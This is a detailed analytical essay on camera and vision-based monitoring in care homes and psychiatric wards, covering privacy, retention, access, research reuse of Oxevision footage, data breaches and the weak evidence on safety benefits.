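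Loving relatives can also intrude on a resident's privacy. Connecticut Public's *'What's going on with mom'* (2026) reports that Jane Garibay, a Connecticut legislator, argued for her state's new law by describing a daughter or son who checks at 11 at night to see "what's going on with mom". The mother may be using a commode at that moment. KFF Health News describes a woman of 96 in a memory-care unit whose daughter calls her on a video device. The calls may well delight the mother, but she can't press any buttons, so the screen "just comes on" and she has no way to decline.

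Families reply that neglect is a worse indignity than a camera. Peters's mother often sat in soaked trousers, went without meals and water, and dropped to 94 pounds. She also had unexplained bruises. Her children complained in person, by phone and by email, and got excuses. Their camera then showed her going for hours without anyone changing her. The gerontologist Eilon Caspi points out that residents with dementia may be unable to report or remember such treatment. An online petition for a national law, *Tell Congress To Enact Laws For Electronic Monitoring*, adds that the camera would be the resident's choice.

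The petition's argument doesn't help a resident who can't choose, but the Peters family's experience is a strong reason to allow a camera when a family suspects neglect. It is a weaker reason to allow a permanent camera that relatives mainly use for reassurance. Washington's rules reflect this difference. Before filming starts, the resident must identify a threat to her health, safety or property and agree with the home on how long the monitoring will last. They must review at least every three months whether she still needs it.

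Many families would find Washington's test too strict. Kari Shaw and her sisters put a camera in their mother's apartment as soon as she moved into assisted living, because a home-care nurse had stolen her pain medication. "Why wait for something to happen?" Shaw told KFF Health News. A regular review would address her objection better than a threat test, because the family could install the camera immediately but would have to keep asking whether their mother wanted it.

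Technical limits involve similar trade-offs. Utah's law, as Levy and colleagues describe it, covers only devices that don't connect to the internet. That stops relatives from watching a resident live, but they also can't see that she has fallen until someone collects the recording.

### Nurses and care workers on camera

A camera has to film staff to catch abuse by them, so a law that excluded staff from filming would defeat much of its purpose. In the Northern Ireland case described earlier, footage from the lounge showed carers doing nothing while a man injured himself. But the same camera films careful staff the whole time they are in the room.

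An alert log like Oxevision's can reveal how fast a nurse works. If she takes four minutes to reset an alert, the log shows the delay, but not that she was stopping another patient from falling. If the software also registers when a second person enters and leaves, a manager could work out how long each visit lasted and compare nurses. Video may show a mistake, such as lifting a patient without a second person or leaving tablets on a table. A microphone can also record what a nurse says to a dying patient and what two aides say about their manager.

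In a 2016 online survey, Berridge asked 273 administrators and other employees of nursing homes and assisted-living facilities about their facilities' policies and use of cameras in residents' rooms. Respondents also wrote in their main concerns and the potential advantages. *Cameras on Beds*, by Berridge, Halpern and Levy, analyses the answers. According to the summary by Levy and colleagues, the most common issue by far was the privacy of residents, roommates, visitors or staff, followed by residents' dignity. Respondents also often worried that cameras would demoralise nursing assistants, make their relationships with residents more guarded and drive more of them to leave.

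No residents or relatives took part in the survey, and employees have obvious reasons to dislike cameras. Respondents were also predicting what cameras would do to morale, so the survey doesn't show that cameras make nursing assistants leave. Still, the concern is plausible for such a poorly paid job. Levy and colleagues give a median wage of $11.87 an hour and turnover estimates from 43% to 86%.

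None of the seven laws required workers' consent. Lawmakers seem to have assumed that anyone who keeps working at the facility accepts the camera, so the main protection for workers is the sign on the door. An aide who reads the sign still has to go in to care for the resident.

In Illinois, a home can't view a family's recordings without written consent. This also gives staff some protection, because managers can't routinely use the recordings to time or discipline them. There is no such barrier when the employer runs the camera. Berridge told KFF Health News that she had seen facilities install cameras in every resident's room, and criticised surveillance that treats workers as "suspects who have to be deterred from bad behavior".

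Nurses' unions object mainly to how employers may use monitoring to reorganise work. National Nurses United (2023), the largest American nurses' union, told the White House that it is dangerous to think "ambient patient monitoring", which uses sensors in the room, can replace in-person care. It said the technology enables models of care designed to cut labour costs. 404 Media reports that Michelle Gutierrez Vo, a president of the union's Californian affiliate, wants unions involved at every stage of development and able to decide "whether and how AI is deployed in the workplace".

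Wells and Park make a broader version of this argument in their November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They held focus groups with nurses, reviewed industry and news sources, and examined three tools in depth, including Oxevision. They argue that employers are introducing AI hastily and almost covertly, and that nurses often have to use untested tools without knowing who is responsible for mistakes. They also say that asking whether a tool works is too narrow, because the tool also changes what nurses do and who has power over them. Focus groups are good at revealing such problems but can't show how common they are.

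Camera footage can affect whether a nurse is held responsible for a fall. If the software misses the fall, the video may still show her walking past the door a minute earlier. An investigator could then blame her for not looking in, even though her employer had told her that the system would raise an alert.

Employers and suppliers say that monitoring helps staff. Cozens, for example, said that Oxevision saves them paperwork. Footage can also clear a nurse whom a patient has wrongly accused, or prove that a patient attacked her. Neither benefit requires the employer to compare how quickly nurses work, so a hospital could reassure staff by promising in writing not to do so.

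When the family owns the camera, employers' arguments are more like those of the unions. Stephen Hanse, who heads a trade group for New York nursing homes, told Newsday that private surveillance could infringe the privacy of staff as well as residents. His concern is reasonable, but homes also have an interest in keeping out cameras that could record evidence against them.

European data protection law applies to a nurse who is recognisable in the footage as well as to the patient. EU law also bans most software that infers workers' emotions, so a program that checks a patient's face for signs of pain should not analyse the nurse's face.

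### Visitors

Visitors have even less say than staff. The laws that Levy and colleagues studied let residents and roommates decide whether to turn the camera off during a visit. A visitor who objects can ask them to turn it off, or can leave. A friend can suggest meeting in the garden, but a doctor or a priest at a deathbed has little choice.

The Illinois form covers the most sensitive visits, listing lawyers, financial planners, intimate partners and ombudsmen (who look into residents' complaints). But the resident still needs someone to turn the camera off. If her daughter controls it through an app, the resident may have to ask her daughter to turn it off before telling a lawyer that she wants to remove the daughter from her will. A lens cover would help only if the resident could reach it or staff would close it for her, and the microphone would also have to be off.

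Some visitors pose a threat, as Levy and colleagues acknowledge, and turning off the camera for every visit would leave the resident unprotected from them. It makes more sense to let the resident decide if she is able to. If she isn't, the home could at least make sure that visits from lawyers and ombudsmen are private.

### Cameras that relatives hide

Relatives hide cameras because they fear that a visible one will lead to retaliation, or that staff will behave well only in front of it. Peters and her sisters put theirs on top of the refrigerator and worried that the facility might evict their mother if staff noticed. The Florida Legislature's analysts reported that residents who try to install cameras may face retaliation or discharge. But several relatives told KFF Health News that administrators had said cameras were not allowed, then never raised the matter again and left the cameras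 in place.

A hidden camera takes away the few protections that other people in the room have. A roommate can't refuse it or set conditions on its use, and aides and visitors don't know to hold private conversations elsewhere.

Of the seven states Levy and colleagues studied, only Texas allowed covert monitoring. A resident or her representative may film there without telling the home, and the law doesn't mention the roommate's consent. The home can't remove the resident because of the covert filming. If the home discovers the camera, the family has to follow the ordinary rules, including getting the roommate's consent. A notice at the entrance warns that monitoring "may not be open and obvious in all cases", but doesn't identify the room.

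Texas also requires the person filming to report abuse or neglect that a recording shows. For this purpose, the law treats them as having watched each recording within 14 days of making it, so a son who films his mother's room can't excuse a failure to report by saying he never watched the video.

Minnesota's 14-day exception seems a better compromise because it lets a family gather evidence before the home can react, but limits how long the camera can stay secret. According to the health department, the family does not have to notify the facility during that period but still needs the roommate's consent. A roommate who knows about the camera could tell staff, which is a weakness, but she should have a say because she has to undress in front of it.

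A court may exclude hidden footage if the family ignored the rules. New Mexico bars it from civil cases against a home that didn't know about the camera, and Louisiana has a similar condition. But ElderLawAnswers describes a case in which the court admitted footage even though not everyone involved had consented. A man had told his son about "strange things" at his facility, and the son set up a camera.

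No New York statute settles whom a resident should tell about a camera, and lawyers disagree. DiScipio would advise a resident to ask only the roommate, while Dalli recommends informing the home as well. When residents move in, some homes make them sign an agreement not to install a camera, so a family that follows Dalli's advice may lose the chance to film.

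## How much footage is kept, who can see it and what it is reused for

Anyone who installs a camera, whether a hospital trust or a resident's daughter, has to decide how much video to save, how long to keep it and who may watch it. Data minimisation applies to all of these decisions, and a system can meet it on one and fail on another. For example, a system can show staff very little video but store a great deal of it.

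### Forty rooms for one day

A care home with 40 rooms and a camera recording continuously in each would produce 40 × 24 = 960 hours of video a day. If staff opened ten 15-second clips per room each day, they would see 40 × 10 × 15 = 6,000 seconds, or about 1.7 hours, which is 0.17% of the video.

The supplier could truthfully say that staff see less than 1% of what the cameras film. But if the system keeps a 24-hour buffer, it holds all 960 hours at any moment, because each new hour replaces the same hour from the day before. The 1.7 hours that staff see matter to a resident who minds being seen by the night staff, but someone who breaks into the storage can get all 960 hours.

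The amount of video a home holds is the amount it saves each day multiplied by the number of days it keeps it:

| What the home saves | How long it keeps it | Video held at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 24 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Clips only | 1 year | 608 hours |
| Everything | 24 hours | 960 hours |
| Everything | 7 days | 6,720 hours |
| Everything | 60 days | 57,600 hours |

A promise to delete footage after 24 hours is little reassurance unless one knows what the system saves. A home that saved only the clips and kept them for a year would hold less video than one that saved everything for a day.

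Ten clips per room may also be too low. Staff could have seen up to 73 hours of clear video through the 17,550 pulse-and-breathing checks they started on Grangewater ward in July 2024, or more than two hours a day. The 15-second limit on each view does not cap the total. Williamson (2026), in *NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial ‘Spy Camera’ Tech*, points out that staff can press the button again or film the screen with their own phones.

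### Continuous recording or event clips

A fall-detection camera could hold only the last two minutes of video instead of a whole day, overwriting it constantly and saving it only if the software detects a fall. Staff could then see how the resident fell and whether she hit her head. With one camera in each of 40 rooms, these temporary recordings would total 80 minutes.

If footage is saved only when software detects an event, a missed fall leaves no clip, and the home may not even learn that the software failed. Abuse is a bigger problem, since a carer who shouts at a resident or leaves her in wet clothes all afternoon triggers no alert. The lounge footage in the Northern Ireland case was useful because it showed carers doing nothing, which no event detector would have saved.

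Event clips therefore suit a home that wants to prevent falls, while continuous recording suits one that is investigating suspected abuse. A home that wants to do both could save event clips by default and record continuously, for a fixed period, only in a room where there is a specific concern. Recording everyone all the time in case abuse occurs is much harder to reconcile with data minimisation.

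### In the camera, in the building or in the cloud

If the software runs inside the camera and sends out only alerts, there is no central store of video to steal. But the camera costs more, and the software has to run on a less powerful processor. Engineers also find it harder to work out why an alert failed, and any saved clips are lost if someone pulls the camera off the wall.

Storing video on the supplier's cloud servers makes updates, repairs and remote viewing easier, and the recordings survive a fire or theft at the home. But one stolen login may give access to cameras in thousands of buildings. A server at the home limits a breach to one site if the home secures it, but small homes rarely employ anyone who knows how.

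A system can also use both on-site and cloud storage. Oxevision's clear video stays on the trust's site, but the system also regularly uploaded blurred video, pulse and breathing rates, and data on movement and location to the cloud, according to a 2021 research protocol. The protocol was released by the BSO, which handles freedom-of-information requests for Northern Ireland's research ethics office. The researchers hoped to retrieve up to 12 months of the uploaded material. A patient who had heard only about 24-hour deletion would not have expected this, though Oxehealth may have changed the arrangement since.

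### How long to keep it

Deleting video early limits how much footage a hacker can steal or a curious manager can browse, but it doesn't stop anyone from watching the live feed.

Early deletion also destroys evidence, sometimes before anyone knows they need it. A bruise that a daughter notices on Monday may date from Friday, and a resident with dementia may never report what happened. Under South Korea's 60-day minimum, the daughter could still ask to see Friday's recording, but a 24-hour buffer would already have overwritten it.

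A hospital can reduce this problem by keeping video only briefly unless there is an unexplained injury, a complaint or a death. Someone outside the ward should be able to order that video be saved, since the staff on duty may be under suspicion. Someone also has to save the video on the day a patient asks for a copy, because European and UK law generally gives the hospital a month to answer, and a system that keeps video for 24 hours will have deleted it long before then.

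Another option is to keep all footage for longer but restrict access to it, as South Korean homes must. This preserves evidence of abuse and prevents casual viewing, but it leaves far more footage for a hacker to steal, and residents have to trust that the restrictions will work.

Deletion also has to include any copies. If a manager exports a clip to an incident file, or an engineer saves one to study a fault, that copy remains after the original is deleted. A resident can therefore learn little about how long the footage will exist from a retention policy that covers only the camera's own storage.

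### Who can open a view

Requiring staff to log in under their own name each time they view video discourages them from watching out of curiosity, and lets a manager find out who did. According to NSUN, Essex Partnership accepted at the Lampard Inquiry that little besides its new internal policies prevented staff from opening live video maliciously.

Logging in takes seconds, which matter if a patient is choking. But Oxevision's clear view is mostly for routine checks, so a trust could require a badge or password for it and let any nurse open the blurred alert view immediately. That would protect the more revealing view with little added risk to patients.

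Access logs are useful only if someone checks them. On a ward where staff open as many views as at Grangewater, there would be too many entries for a manager to check by hand, so software would have to flag odd patterns, such as one person repeatedly opening the same bedroom's view without an alert. Logging which device was used is much less useful than logging which person used it, because several nurses share a tablet. Logs also can't show whether someone used a phone to photograph or film the screen.

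A list of who can access the system should also include the supplier. Williamson reports that Oxehealth switched on the cameras on one Oxford Health ward before the project's start date, and before patients had been told about them or asked for consent. According to the trust's own report, this caused "loss of credibility in the eyes of patients". A hospital could require its own staff to approve each supplier connection to the system, with permission expiring after an hour, but repairs would take longer, particularly at night.

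### Police and courts

Footage recorded for a patient's care can be used as evidence against them. UK data protection law lets a hospital share footage with the police without the patient's consent if they need it to investigate a crime, though the hospital can usually refuse unless there is a court order. In the US, HIPAA also permits disclosure in response to a warrant or court order, and in some other circumstances. For example, if a patient hits a nurse while psychotic, footage from a camera installed to check his breathing could be used as evidence of the assault.

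A video of a patient hitting a nurse could also show that the nurse hit him first. Patients on psychiatric wards often struggle to be believed, so some would want the recording kept. Neither side can use it once the system has deleted it, so the choice between keeping video for 24 hours and for 60 days largely determines which disputes it can settle. Before patients agree to the camera, hospitals should tell them that recordings may be used in disputes.

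### Research on Oxevision footage

The best-documented case of secondary use is *Inpatient Safety in Mental Health*, a study of what happens before patients harm themselves, have accidents or become violent. London South Bank University sponsored it and Oxehealth paid for it. The application that the BSO released names three trusts, including Essex Partnership, and six wards to begin with.

The researchers planned to collect the trusts' incident reports and choose 20 incidents to study in detail. For each, they would examine pulse and breathing data and blurred video from the two hours before it happened. The video would total 40 hours and show people in their bedrooms, in many cases shortly before they hurt themselves. The researchers also planned to look at periods without incidents for comparison, and to keep the study data on Oxehealth's servers for five years.

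The researchers did not plan to ask patients for consent. The application gave two main reasons: the data were anonymous, and nobody could predict who would be involved in an incident or appropriately discuss it with them beforehand. The second reason explains why researchers couldn't ask just before an incident, but they could have asked for general permission on admission or approached patients after recovery. Some patients would have refused and some would have died, so the sample would have been less complete.

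The claim of anonymity rested on weak evidence. Oxehealth had held pictures of famous people one metre from the camera and asked viewers to match the pixelated images to a list of names. It then checked with each software release that the pixelation hadn't changed. Patients are usually further from the camera, so the short distance made the test harder to pass. But the test covered only faces in pictures, not whether someone could recognise a patient by her body, movements or room, or by combining the video with the incident report, which would give her age, her sex, the date and a description of what happened.

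An ethics committee gave the study a favourable opinion on 6 October 2021, nine days after the date on the application, according to the study's entry in the public register, the Health Research Authority's *Inpatient Safety in MH*. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to concerns raised about the Inpatient Safety in Mental Health* (2024) says the committee used a shorter review meant for studies that raise no material ethical issues, because the researchers had said they would analyse only anonymised data collected during routine care.

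In 2024, people complained that the Oxevision data were not anonymous. The committee reconsidered the study in August and said it would not have given a favourable opinion if it had known that the images were "not truly anonymous". The sponsor replied, but they could not agree on whether the images were anonymous. The committee therefore suspended its favourable opinion, so the study had to pause until there was a new one.

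Campaigners and journalists have described this in stronger terms. NSUN says the Health Research Authority deemed the research unethical, and Williamson says it "retracted" its approval. The Authority's statement says the committee suspended its opinion. The committee objected to the information it had received about anonymity, and did not rule out all study of such video.

The researchers may have examined some patients' video before the suspension. The study was due to end in March 2023, more than a year before the committee looked at it again. The instruction to pause suggests that it was still running, but the Authority did not say in its statement how much video the researchers had already examined. The register entry still showed the favourable opinion in November 2025.

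The dispute over anonymity resembles *EDPS v SRB*. The trusts would keep the key linking the coded incident reports to patients, so the sponsor could argue that the researchers couldn't identify anyone. That argument is weaker because the researchers weren't separate from the supplier or the wards. The team included Oxehealth staff, and each trust had its own investigator.

Studying warning signs of suicide is valuable, and admitting that the images were identifiable wouldn't necessarily have ended the research. In England and Wales, researchers can apply under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006 to use confidential patient information without consent. They have to explain why they can't reasonably ask for consent or use anonymous data, which wasn't discussed in the shorter review.

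### How suppliers describe their reuse of video

Oxehealth's public description of the study was less complete than the protocol. On a web page about precursors to self-harm and suicide, Oxehealth described the system's contribution as "anonymised Oxevision log data", such as where in the room someone moved. The protocol also listed blurred video, which someone reading only the web page would probably not have expected.

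According to the protocol, Oxehealth's software also occasionally retrieved data and blurred images so that the company could review the system's performance. Most patients would probably object less to this than to an academic study of self-harm, but video recorded for their care still leaves the ward for the company's purposes.

Verkada, an American company that sells cameras to hospitals, schools and other businesses, promised "best-in-class data security tools" in its privacy policy and claimed to comply with HIPAA. Its staff could open customers' live feeds and stored video to provide technical support. A promise about security doesn't settle how often employees may view footage or what else they may do with it.

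Suppliers of fall detectors have a reason to want customers' video, because real falls are rare and actors falling onto mats don't move like frail people of 85. The most useful footage for improving the software therefore shows residents at their most vulnerable. Better software would help future residents, but deleting a resident's clip doesn't remove its influence from software already trained on it. So a promise to honour withdrawal of consent gives less protection for footage used in training than for footage that is only stored.

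A care home can't tell what a supplier will do with its footage from a general phrase such as "to improve our services". The contract should state separately whether the supplier may use video for repairs, performance checks, training and outside research. It should also state whether the video is clear or blurred and how long each copy is kept. Residents should be able to refuse the use of their video for training and outside research and still have the fall detector.

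### Verkada, 2021

On 8 March 2021 an intruder got into Verkada's network and gained access to more than 150,000 live cameras. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024) states that the intruder watched patients in psychiatric hospitals, some of them resting in bed, as well as people in women's health clinics and prisoners in their cells.

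Verkada had been warned about its security. In December 2020 someone installed malware on one of its servers after an employee forgot to restore the security settings. Verkada didn't notice for more than two weeks, until Amazon, which hosted its data, flagged the activity. The company's logs were so poor that investigators couldn't establish whether the attacker had taken anything. In February 2021 a consultancy reported several critical weaknesses, including in how Verkada monitored accounts and controlled administrators' privileges.

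In March the intruder used a flaw in Verkada's customer-support server to take over a support account with "Super Admin" rights. The complaint blames the flaw on a badly handled update. The intruder opened thousands of cameras, watched some for more than 90 minutes, searched footage with the company's tools for finding people, and copied several gigabytes of data, including stored video and sound. The intruder then told the press, and Verkada learned of the breach when a journalist asked for comment.

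Infosecurity Magazine's *Verkada Facing Penalty After Hackers Viewed Sensitive Video Footage* reports that Verkada says there is no evidence the intruder accessed any cameras beyond some of those belonging to 97 customers. That is compatible with the complaint, since 97 customers can own thousands of cameras.

Limiting the support account would have been the most useful safeguard. If support staff could open a hospital's cameras only after the hospital approved a session, one stolen account would have exposed very little. Alerts about unusual viewing could have ended the intrusion within minutes instead of hours. Shorter retention would have left less stored video to copy, but would not have protected the live video. Blurring patients' faces inside the camera would have hidden them even from the Super Admin.

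The government sued Verkada in August 2024 on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, and the company agreed to pay $2.95 million to settle. The payment was for unlawful marketing emails, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Penalizes Cloud-Based Physical Security Company for Data Security and CAN-SPAM Violations* (2024), so Verkada paid no fine for exposing psychiatric patients. For its security failures, it must introduce multi-factor authentication, test its systems every year and certify its compliance annually for 20 years, according to JD Supra's *Camera Company Will Pay $2.95 Million to Settle Security Claims*.

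### An Indian maternity hospital, 2025

On 17 February 2025 a video of a nurse giving a woman an injection in an Indian maternity hospital began circulating online. The staff hadn't known of any leak and seem to have heard about it from a reporter, according to the news site Vibes of India (2026). The BBC's *Hackers steal maternity ward CCTV videos in India cybercrime racket* reports that videos on YouTube directed viewers to channels on the messaging service Telegram, where they could buy longer videos for 800 to 2,000 rupees ($9 to $22).

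Police discovered that the hospital was one of many victims. They told the BBC that hackers had stolen footage from at least 50,000 cameras across the country. fnnews (2025) reports about 50,000 videos from more than 80 CCTV systems, which sounds more plausible. Police arrested eight people, and a lawyer for three of them denies they were involved in the hacking.

Many of the hacked systems were connected to the internet and still had their default password, such as "Admin123". The hackers broke into others with software that tried thousands of combinations. A unique password and a limit on failed attempts would probably have stopped most of these break-ins. Keeping the system off the internet would have been safer still, but the hospital could not then have viewed its cameras remotely. A shorter retention period would have helped less, because hackers with a live connection can make their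 own recordings.

The hospital's director said that the cameras in the examination and injection rooms were there to protect doctors from false allegations, but a chaperone could have done that without creating a recording. The hospital has since removed cameras from sensitive areas.

None of the women complained to the police, so an officer had to file the complaint. The police said that patients feared being identified. The number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of the harm such leaks cause. The arrests didn't end the trade. Kava and Mukundan (2026), in *Hospital CCTV clips of women are being leaked and sold as porn*, describe joining a Telegram channel and paying 1,500 rupees for more than a thousand clips from hospitals, homes, hostels and theatres. Some of the hospital footage they examined showed women giving birth or lying unconscious in intensive care.

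### South Korean clinics, 2026

In autumn 2026 the office of Heo Jong-sik, a South Korean legislator, found 80 videos from the country's hospitals and clinics on foreign pornography sites. They showed patients receiving treatment and changing clothes. Twenty-one seem to come from one obstetrics and gynaecology clinic in Seoul (Yoon, 2026, *Hospital treatment, changing-room videos recirculate on overseas porn sites*). The year before, police had caught four people suspected of hacking cameras and selling the recordings.

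Much of the leaked hospital footage is thought to come from cameras that send video over a network. Most of it was filmed in consulting rooms, waiting rooms and wards, not in operating rooms, where South Korean law requires cameras. Critics see this as a gap in the medical law's rules on managing CCTV, according to 이 (2026), in *진료 받고 옷 갈아입는 모습까지…병원 CCTV 영상, 해외 음란물 사이트 대거 유출*. 신 (2026), in *산부인과 영상, 음란사이트 유출*, reports that the health minister, Jeong Eun-kyeong, promised to draw up a plan with the private sector to strengthen the security of medical information.

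Keeping these cameras off the internet would have made them much harder to hack, and a clinic with no camera where patients undress would have had no such video for hackers to steal. Better deletion can't help the patients now, because the videos reappeared on other sites after police asked for one site to be blocked.

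## Whether monitoring helps enough to justify the intrusion

A bedroom camera can be a proportionate intrusion only if it achieves something. The evidence that it does is weak for psychiatric wards, a little better for falls at night and almost non-existent for abuse. Most of this evidence comes from studies that compare a ward before and after cameras were installed. The effects of anything else that changed at the same time, such as staffing or the mix of patients, can be mistaken for effects of the cameras.

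### Reviews of the evidence on psychiatric wards

The most thorough review is *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives* (Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues, 2024). It comes from a research unit that advises the government and NHS on mental health policy and is funded by NIHR, England's public funder of health research. The reviewers found 32 studies of surveillance technologies on psychiatric wards, including CCTV and body-worn cameras, and rated 16 as low quality, five as medium and 11 as high. The results on self-harm, violence and cost were inconsistent or weak, and the studies measured such different things that the reviewers couldn't combine them. They concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show that these technologies improve safety or save money.

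Nine of the 32 studies (28.1%) declared a conflict of interest, such as funding from a company that sells the technology. That figure understates how common conflicts are in research on bedroom cameras, because eight of the nine studies of vision-based monitoring systems declared one. Griffiths and colleagues rated those eight as low quality. They rated the ninth, an interview study, as high quality, but it didn't measure whether patients were safer.

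A shorter review, CQC's *Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units*, also found limited evidence. The consultancy SQW, which carried out the review for the regulator, noted that much of this evidence came from organisations with an interest in the technology or organisations campaigning against it.

The Essex inquiry commissioned its own assessment from Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, statisticians at Oxford University, who read 45 papers. In July, they told the inquiry there was "low to moderate support" for the idea that these systems may improve some safety outcomes (Lampard Inquiry, 2026). About a third of the papers had a conflict of interest when they were written. The statisticians didn't see a systematic bias in the results, but said they had too few papers to detect one.

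Nobody has run a randomised trial of Oxevision on psychiatric wards. Fiona Scolding KC, who represents the maker, suggested that a trial could be unethical because the comparison group would miss out on the benefit. Donnelly replied that this would be a concern if there were already compelling evidence of a benefit, but not while the benefit is unknown. She thought researchers could randomise either patients or rooms, though they would have to think carefully about consent and privacy. Such a trial could measure self-harm and falls, but it would have to be enormous to measure deaths, which are much rarer.

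### Did self-harm fall by 44% or 22%?

Several of the main evaluations come from one trust, Coventry and Warwickshire. Health Technology Wales (2024) warned that the studies it examined came from the same trust and research team, and that some patients may have been in more than one study. Three positive results from one trust are therefore weaker evidence than three from different parts of the country.

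One of these evaluations, published in 2022, followed 31 patients on a men's psychiatric intensive care ward with cameras in 12 bedrooms. Two of its authors worked for Oxehealth. In the year after the cameras were installed, there were fewer assaults than in the year before, and staff gave fast-acting sedatives after an assault less often. Assaults in the bedrooms also fell, but by too little to rule out chance. There may simply have been too few bedroom assaults to show a clear change, but the result leaves open whether the cameras contributed to the overall drop.

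The trust's best-known result concerns self-harm. *Non-contact monitoring to support care in acute inpatient mental health* (Ndebele, Wright and colleagues, 2024) compared one male and one female ward that got Oxevision with control wards. It reported a 44% relative reduction in bedroom self-harm and a 48% relative reduction in bedroom ligature incidents. Oxehealth employees were again involved in the study.

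Self-harm on the wards with cameras actually fell by only 22%. The rest of the 44% comes from the control wards, where self-harm rose. A 22% reduction means that the rate after installation was 0.78 times the rate before. For the relative reduction to be 44%, the rate on the control wards must have risen to about 1.39 times its earlier level:

1 − (0.78 ÷ 1.39) = 0.44

The 44% figure therefore assumes that self-harm would also have risen by about 39% on the camera wards without cameras. Nobody knows why it rose on the control wards. The 22% reduction was not statistically significant, and the data were also compatible with an increase.

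In a published critique, Chua and colleagues argued that comparing a decrease on one ward with an increase on another exaggerates the benefit. The statisticians told the Lampard Inquiry that this criticism was fair. But using control wards is normally better than a simple before-and-after comparison, and Donnelly said she would have been much more impressed if self-harm had risen across a large number of control wards. With so few wards, a handful of patients who often hurt themselves could account for the difference. In *Correction*, Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues (2025) amended their review to point out the 22% figure and acknowledged Stop Oxevision.

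### The retracted meta-analysis and its successor

In 2023, Kekic and colleagues published a meta-analysis on Oxevision. A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies, which can reveal an effect that each study was too small to show. The journal later retracted the paper because the authors hadn't declared in the conflict-of-interest section that some of them worked for Oxehealth. They had listed Oxehealth in their affiliations, but the journal hides those from reviewers. Kekic disagreed with the retraction on behalf of all the authors.

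The retraction concerned disclosure, but the study had other problems. National Elf Service's *The enforced use of cameras in patients' bedrooms* criticised it for combining dissimilar data from different wards and trusts and not reporting how severe the self-harm was. Without that information, a ward where patients scratch themselves less but attempt suicide as often could look safer. Self-harm rates also varied widely between patients, particularly on one of the control wards.

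In 2026 the researchers published an extended version covering six trusts and five outcomes: self-harm, falls, assaults, physical restraint and rapid tranquilisation. They described a "promising association" between the system and fewer safety incidents, and called for studies with stronger controls. A critique listed on the same website as Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026) argues that the association was not statistically significant for four of the five outcomes.

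If so, the remaining result is weak support. If an intervention has no effect and researchers test five independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. But four non-significant results don't prove that the cameras do nothing, since the studies may have been too small. Christodoulou's more basic concern was that the method assumes the cameras have the same true effect everywhere, and the researchers hadn't formally tested whether the studies were similar enough for that.

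### Savings from watching patients less

Savings have also been part of the case for buying the cameras. Malcolm and colleagues (2022), in *Economic evaluation of a vision-based patient monitoring and management system*, estimated that the system saves £272 per patient on acute wards for adults and £4,591 per patient on wards for older people with dementia. Oxehealth paid their employer, a consultancy, to develop the economic model.

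Most of the savings come from less one-to-one observation, in which a member of staff stays with a patient. For acute wards, Malcolm and colleagues assumed a 20% reduction in those hours, but the confidence interval runs from a 36% reduction to a 13% increase. When they left out one-to-one observation, the savings on acute wards disappeared. For dementia wards, they assumed a 71% reduction. The researchers who had measured that reduction didn't analyse it further because, they said, a policy on these wards had changed during the study, so the larger saving on dementia wards is no more reliable than the saving on acute wards.

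The same group's model for psychiatric intensive care is equally fragile. The estimated saving fell from about £72,000 per ward each year to £1,140 without one-to-one observation. In July 2026 a journal retracted another economic study, by Buckley and colleagues, partly because the authors hadn't had access to all the clinical data behind their model. They agreed to the retraction.

These models also count it as a benefit that staff will spend less time with patients, which is what bereaved families fear most. Patients who no longer need constant company would gain if they could sleep undisturbed, but frightened patients would be worse off if they were left alone with a camera. When asked about this at the Lampard Inquiry, Donnelly said that clinical studies would have to measure such effects before economists could include them.

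### Accurate readings and better care

The technical evidence is strongest for measuring pulse and breathing. The statisticians found that the camera's readings can be comparable to ward staff's if the patient is still and the system can take several readings. The studies covered a limited range of skin tones, and tattoos can interfere with the readings. The research on psychiatric patients didn't report skin tone, so it is unclear how well the system works for everyone on a typical English ward.

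Conditions are often worse in daily use than in tests. On Grangewater ward, staff got a reading from 45% of the checks they started. Even an accurate reading helps the patient only if someone acts on it, and the accuracy studies didn't measure whether patients did better as a result.

A camera could be worth having, even without evidence from a trial, when a patient in seclusion is heavily sedated and nurses can't safely approach her. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a patient who would let a nurse take her pulse.

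### 1,774 incidents and three deaths

The maker counted 1,774 incidents in which its system supported staff. Williamson reports that it later said the system had flagged 935 ligature incidents and 436 self-harm events on the Essex wards alone. These counts are not enough to estimate how many lives the system saved, because staff might have found some of these patients in time anyway, on their next round or because they heard something.

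But monitoring can also fail, because staff do not hear an alert, because they do not respond to it, or because the system does not raise one. According to Hits Radio, a lawyer for the family of 16-year-old Elise Sebastian says that staff muted the alerts and left her alone for nearly 30 minutes before finding her unresponsive. Sophie Alderman's mother says that nobody answered an alert when her daughter was dying. *A response to “Surveillance is not safety”* (Dewa, Hafferty and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the system at Broadmoor, a high-secure hospital, failed to detect that a patient was deteriorating before their death.

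Neither the deaths nor the 1,774 incidents show whether the cameras made patients more or less safe overall. Patients also die on wards without cameras. A patient whose alert was muted may have been no worse off than if there had been no alert, unless staff had been visiting her less because they trusted the system. To find out, researchers would have to compare rates of serious harm on similar wards with and without cameras.

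Even that comparison could mislead if it relied on incident reports. A camera may reveal self-harm that staff would otherwise not have noticed, making the ward look more dangerous. Counting injuries that need hospital treatment would avoid much of this problem, because those are hard to miss.

Evidence to the Lampard Inquiry helps explain how alerts go unanswered. Dawn Low, who worked on the Essex wards, said the noise was constant and her colleagues seemed to ignore it. Jill Archibald, the inquiry's nursing expert, said the system works only if someone is assigned to carry the tablet and respond. In her experience it had added work instead of saving time, though it showed staff what was happening in bedrooms when they weren't there. She recommended national standards for the minimum response to an alert. Leicestershire's mental health trust piloted Oxevision and decided against it, partly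 because the trust considered the evidence insufficient.

### Falls

The most encouraging result for dementia care comes from two wards in Coventry and Warwickshire, where the trust put cameras in half of the 24 bedrooms. Wright and Singh compared the year before installation with the following 22 months. Night-time bedroom falls dropped by 48%, from 1.14 to 0.59 per patient, according to the figures Malcolm and colleagues used. If the cameras caused this drop, they prevented roughly one fall for every two patients, which would justify a good deal of filming. But the study covered only two wards in a single hospital and had no control group.

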